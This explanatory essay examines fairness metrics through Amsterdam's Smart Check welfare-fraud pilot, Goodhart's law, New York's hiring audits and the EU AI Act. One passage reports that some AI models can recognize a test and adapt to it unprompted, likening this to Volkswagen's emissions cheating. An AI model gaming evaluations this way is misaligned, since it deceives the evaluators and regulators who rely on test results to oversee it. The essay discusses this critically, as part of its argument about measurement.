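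Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The Max Planck Society's summary gives the date as 2025, the year the journalists published their investigation. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model.

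The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

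Berkers and Chen have a point about bias, since the model's errors in the pilot were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers'. But the city had a better reason to stop. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations and find more problems per investigation, and it did neither. Even so, the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody could compare the model's judgements with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

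### What welfare clients objected to

The city had consulted its data protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte, and they approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, did not approve it, and after its members objected, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. The council stopped cooperating after six months and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

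The council argued that an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city could reply that caseworkers already screen everyone, and that a good algorithm would spare honest applicants some investigations. The pilot's results went against that reply, but they could not show whether catching three people out of every 100 applicants justifies having a program score the other 97.

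Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, said it had wanted to know whether the program was "to my advantage or disadvantage". The fairness metric did not measure this, because it only compared groups. If the city had wrongly flagged twice as many cases in every group, the groups would still have had equal shares.

Advocates also objected to the program's purpose. Van der Vliet and others thought the city should deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Every test of Smart Check was based on the assumption that the city should look for mistakes in applications, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether officials should look for eligible people instead.

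The council could advise on the project but not stop it. Elected city councillors had little say either, because officials told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, later said that questions such as what counts as bias belong to politics or ethics and can't be put "into a checkbox".

### When a metric becomes a target

Amsterdam's engineers adjusted their model until the metric the city cared about was nearly equal for two groups. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, gave a reason to be wary of this. People who know how others will assess them start working towards the metric instead of what it is meant to track. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

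*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do the same. The paper adds that some models can recognize a test and may adapt to it without anyone telling them to. Test questions can also leak into training data, so a rising score may mean only that the model has seen the questions. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several benchmarks had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

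They recommend several metrics instead of one overall score, in which a gain in something else can hide a fall in safety. They also want every major evaluation to expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it is supposed to. One warning sign is a benchmark score that keeps rising while results in real use do not improve.

They think every metric becomes less reliable when there is enough pressure to improve it, but some are much harder to game than others. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on the questions, but it is much harder to fake a reduction in deaths in a medical trial. This is another reason for regulators to prefer outcomes to scores when they can get outcome data.

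### How enforcing fairness can hurt people

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) apply the same reasoning to fairness metrics. They discuss a method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, which equalizes error rates by giving each group its own threshold. When one threshold per group isn't enough, the method chooses partly at random which threshold applies to a person.

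Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who gets preventive treatment with severe side effects, and the model works better for group A than for group B. With invented figures, the hospital could equalize the error rates like this:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people who get treatment | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Well people who get it needlessly | 15% | 10% | 10% |

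To do this, the hospital withholds treatment from a random third of the people in group A whom the model flags. Of every 100 ill people in A, 30 lose a treatment they needed, and of every 100 well people in A, 5 avoid the side effects. Nobody in group B is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Also, of two people in group A with identical records, one may be treated and the other not.

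Requiring equal treatment rates can also do harm. Suppose a disease is equally common in groups A and B but often causes no symptoms in A. To treat the same share of each group, doctors would have to treat more people in A without knowing which of them were ill, and some healthy people would suffer side effects.

Weerts and colleagues accept some adjustments. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer, rejecting someone from an advantaged group opens a place for someone else. If managers mark down everyone in a group by about the same amount, a lower threshold for that group can correct the error. An engineer therefore needs to know why the rates differ before equalizing them. The paper relies on simplified examples and considers only immediate effects, so it shows that enforcing a metric can hurt people but not how often it does. Smart Check is a real case in which correcting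 for nationality made the model less fair to parents.

### New York's hiring audits

Some governments require fairness tests. Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups.

An employer can improve such a comparison without helping anyone. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews, making women's selection rate 60% of men's. If the employer drops 20 of the men and interviews nobody in their place, the rates become equal, but no additional woman gets an interview. A tool that selects people at random would also do well on this comparison, as in the coin-tossing example.

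The audits are still useful despite these problems. A large gap between groups is a good reason to investigate a tool, and a rejected applicant would have little chance of discovering the gap without an audit. But a regulator who wants to know whether a tool is any good must also ask what it measures and whether it predicts job performance.

### European law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act covers far more than hiring. It became law in 2024, and a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed some of its main requirements in 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives these dates:

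| Requirements | Date |
|---|---|
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in eight listed areas | 2 December 2027, postponed by 16 months |
| Other high-risk systems | August 2028 |

The duties for the eight areas have not changed, and include managing risks, checking the quality of data and providing human oversight. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but leaves open which label they should predict accurately. The hospital software that predicted costs well would have looked accurate to anyone who accepted cost as the label.

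Some organizations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that these organizations must describe how they will use the system, identify the groups it affects, assess the risks, and plan how to reduce them and correct mistakes. The Act encourages them to involve the affected groups "where appropriate" but does not always require it.

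Amsterdam's experience suggests that such assessments are not enough. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, lists a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment. Neither prevented the reversed bias, which appeared only when the city used the model on live applications. Gasser and colleagues note that the AI Act also requires monitoring and reports of serious incidents after a high-risk system goes on sale. Those requirements may be more useful than the assessments done beforehand, provided somebody checks the right groups for bias.

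People disagree about the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Ragnedda and Ruiu see the delay as a chance to improve the assessments while officials finish the standards and guidance.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence makes the evidence harder to gather. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to keep records and disclose incidents early. It is a weaker argument for requiring a particular score, because a badly chosen target can itself cause harm.

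Some rules don't need a score. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says that the same amendments expanded restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and on AI-generated images of child abuse. Lawmakers did not need to set an acceptable error rate to decide that people should not make this material.

### American law and the charge of false results

The US federal government has moved away from fairness requirements. The Pulitzer Center article reports that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and removed equity considerations from national technology policy. The administration has also retreated from disparate-impact rules, which cover practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. A December 2025 executive order argued that duties to prevent discrimination may force AI models to give false results.

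Changing a system's output to make groups look more equal can introduce errors. If a chatbot misreported crime statistics so that two groups looked alike, its answer would be false. Likewise, if an applicant's risk of having made a mistake really is 30%, a developer who changes the score to 20% to make groups more equal has made it less accurate.

Smart Check may be an example. Its engineers reduced the weight of some real cases because of the applicants' nationality. They had no clear evidence that caseworkers had been too harsh on non-Dutch applicants, and the city's comparison suggested the opposite. They may have corrected for a bias that wasn't in the records, which could help explain why the model became harsher on Dutch applicants in the pilot.

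But the argument assumes that the existing labels are true. Smart Check's labels recorded officials' judgements, so a model that matched them perfectly would have repeated any mistakes the officials made. A rule that forced the hospital in the cost study to predict chronic conditions instead of costs would have made its results less false.

The argument also depends on treating decisions as predictions. A policy such as "investigate everyone above 30%" can be wise or unjust, but it cannot be true or false in the way that an estimate of an applicant's risk can. An employer or agency can often reduce a disparity by changing the policy without changing the scores. Critics may object that using different thresholds for different groups treats people with the same risk unequally. This is a serious objection about fairness, but it is not evidence that the model's results are false.

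A court that heard the argument could ask what the label records and whether anyone has checked it against another measure of the same thing. A duty that changes the scores probably does make them less true if the label is accurate, but matching a wrong label is not evidence of truth. Supporters of fairness rules also need evidence about the label, because a gap between groups does not by itself prove that the label is biased.

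### Tracking harms and questioning goals

Two proposals from 2026 would change what regulators ask for. In August, Ragnedda and Ruiu called for audits to examine who sets a system's goals. In November, Esmer and Ozel called for a standardized, independently verified system to track AI harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026). That is a 55% increase, but the figures lack a denominator, the problem Santoro describes. A standard tracking system could help by recording how much people use AI as well as how often it goes wrong.

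AI reporting could start with a few serious harms and expand over time, as financial reporting did. According to an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardize company reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Investors came to support wider reporting, companies found the data useful, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. But harm is harder to define than revenue, and Porter's history of accounting shows that even standard categories can mislead.

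Independent checking can also fail, because an assessor can verify every number in a report that measures the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessors could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

Ragnedda and Ruiu are worried about exactly this. They use the term "bias laundering" for what happens when an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, tests the system against it, and presents the result with the authority of an audit. Nobody has to be acting in bad faith. They want every important audit to answer four questions, and Smart Check shows what the answers might look like:

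| Question | Smart Check |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | City officials, who started the project in 2019 |
| Who controls the system? | The city, which built it and could disclose the code |
| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | The city hoped to save money and spare honest applicants; people with wrong flags bore the errors |
| Who can contest the decision? | Several employees reviewed each flagged case, but the Participation Council could not stop the project |

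The city does well on control, because no vendor could keep the model secret. It does worse on who defined the problem, because the people most affected joined the discussion about two years after the project began, which an error rate would not have shown.

The answers still don't determine what the city should have done. Welfare recipients have a strong claim to be heard about investigations into them, but other residents pay for the benefits and also have an interest in preventing mistakes. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence a system's goals before anyone uses it. Their proposal would still need a rule for what happens when a community says no.

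The two proposals would work well together because each finds problems that the other misses. Standard tracking could have shown that Smart Check was producing more investigations than the old process, but not whether Amsterdam should have been looking for unclaimed benefits instead. Questions about goals would have raised that alternative, but they could not have revealed the reversed bias. If a regulator could use only one, tracking would be better for systems whose purpose hardly anyone disputes, such as tumour detection. Questions about goals would be better for welfare investigations or pretrial detention, where people dispute the purpose.

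### How to justify and report a metric

An organization that relies on a metric should be able to explain why it chose that one. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) recommends that the organization first decide what a broad idea such as fairness means in its situation, and then find a metric that fits that meaning. Publishing every available metric does not avoid the choice, because someone must still decide which results are acceptable.

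They illustrate this with research on insurance by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi. Insurance spreads costs across a group, which people can understand in two ways. Under "risk solidarity", everyone shares the cost of everyone's risks, as in health systems where sick and healthy people pay the same premium. Under "chance solidarity", people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as in most car insurance.

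Suppose one group of drivers averages €600 a year in claims and another group of the same size averages €400. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, everyone would pay €500 under risk solidarity, while under chance solidarity the first group would pay €600 and the second €400. An auditor who tested for equal premiums would reject chance solidarity, and one who tested whether drivers paying the same premium posed the same risk would reject risk solidarity. An auditor would have to decide what the insurance is for before choosing the right test.

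Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect people to keep disagreeing about such meanings, so they advise organizations to state which one they adopted and why. An organization could do that by following these steps:

1. Say what decision the metric will inform, and what result would lead to rejecting or withdrawing the system.
2. Explain why the metric fits the purpose, and check it against another measure of the same thing.
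3. State the value choice in a sentence that people outside the organization can understand and dispute.
4. Name whoever made the choice, and record who objected and why.
5. Report how the system does on the main alternatives, especially if they give a different verdict.
6. List the groups, harms and wrongs that nobody measured.
7. Set a date for checking whether the metric still works, and publish what happened when people used the system.

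For Smart Check, part of the record might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of each group wrongly flagged |
| Reason | Needless investigations hurt people, so groups should bear them equally |
| Value choice | A group's overall burden matters more than the risk to each person who did nothing wrong |
| Who chose it | City officials; the Participation Council opposed the whole project |
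| Alternative metric | After the correction, groups differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong |
| Not measured | Effects on parents; people entitled to welfare who had not applied |

An organization could fill in such a form carelessly. But the third row would have given the Participation Council something specific to dispute, and the last row might have prompted someone to check the results for parents before the pilot.

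Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the city has left in the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it ended the pilot.
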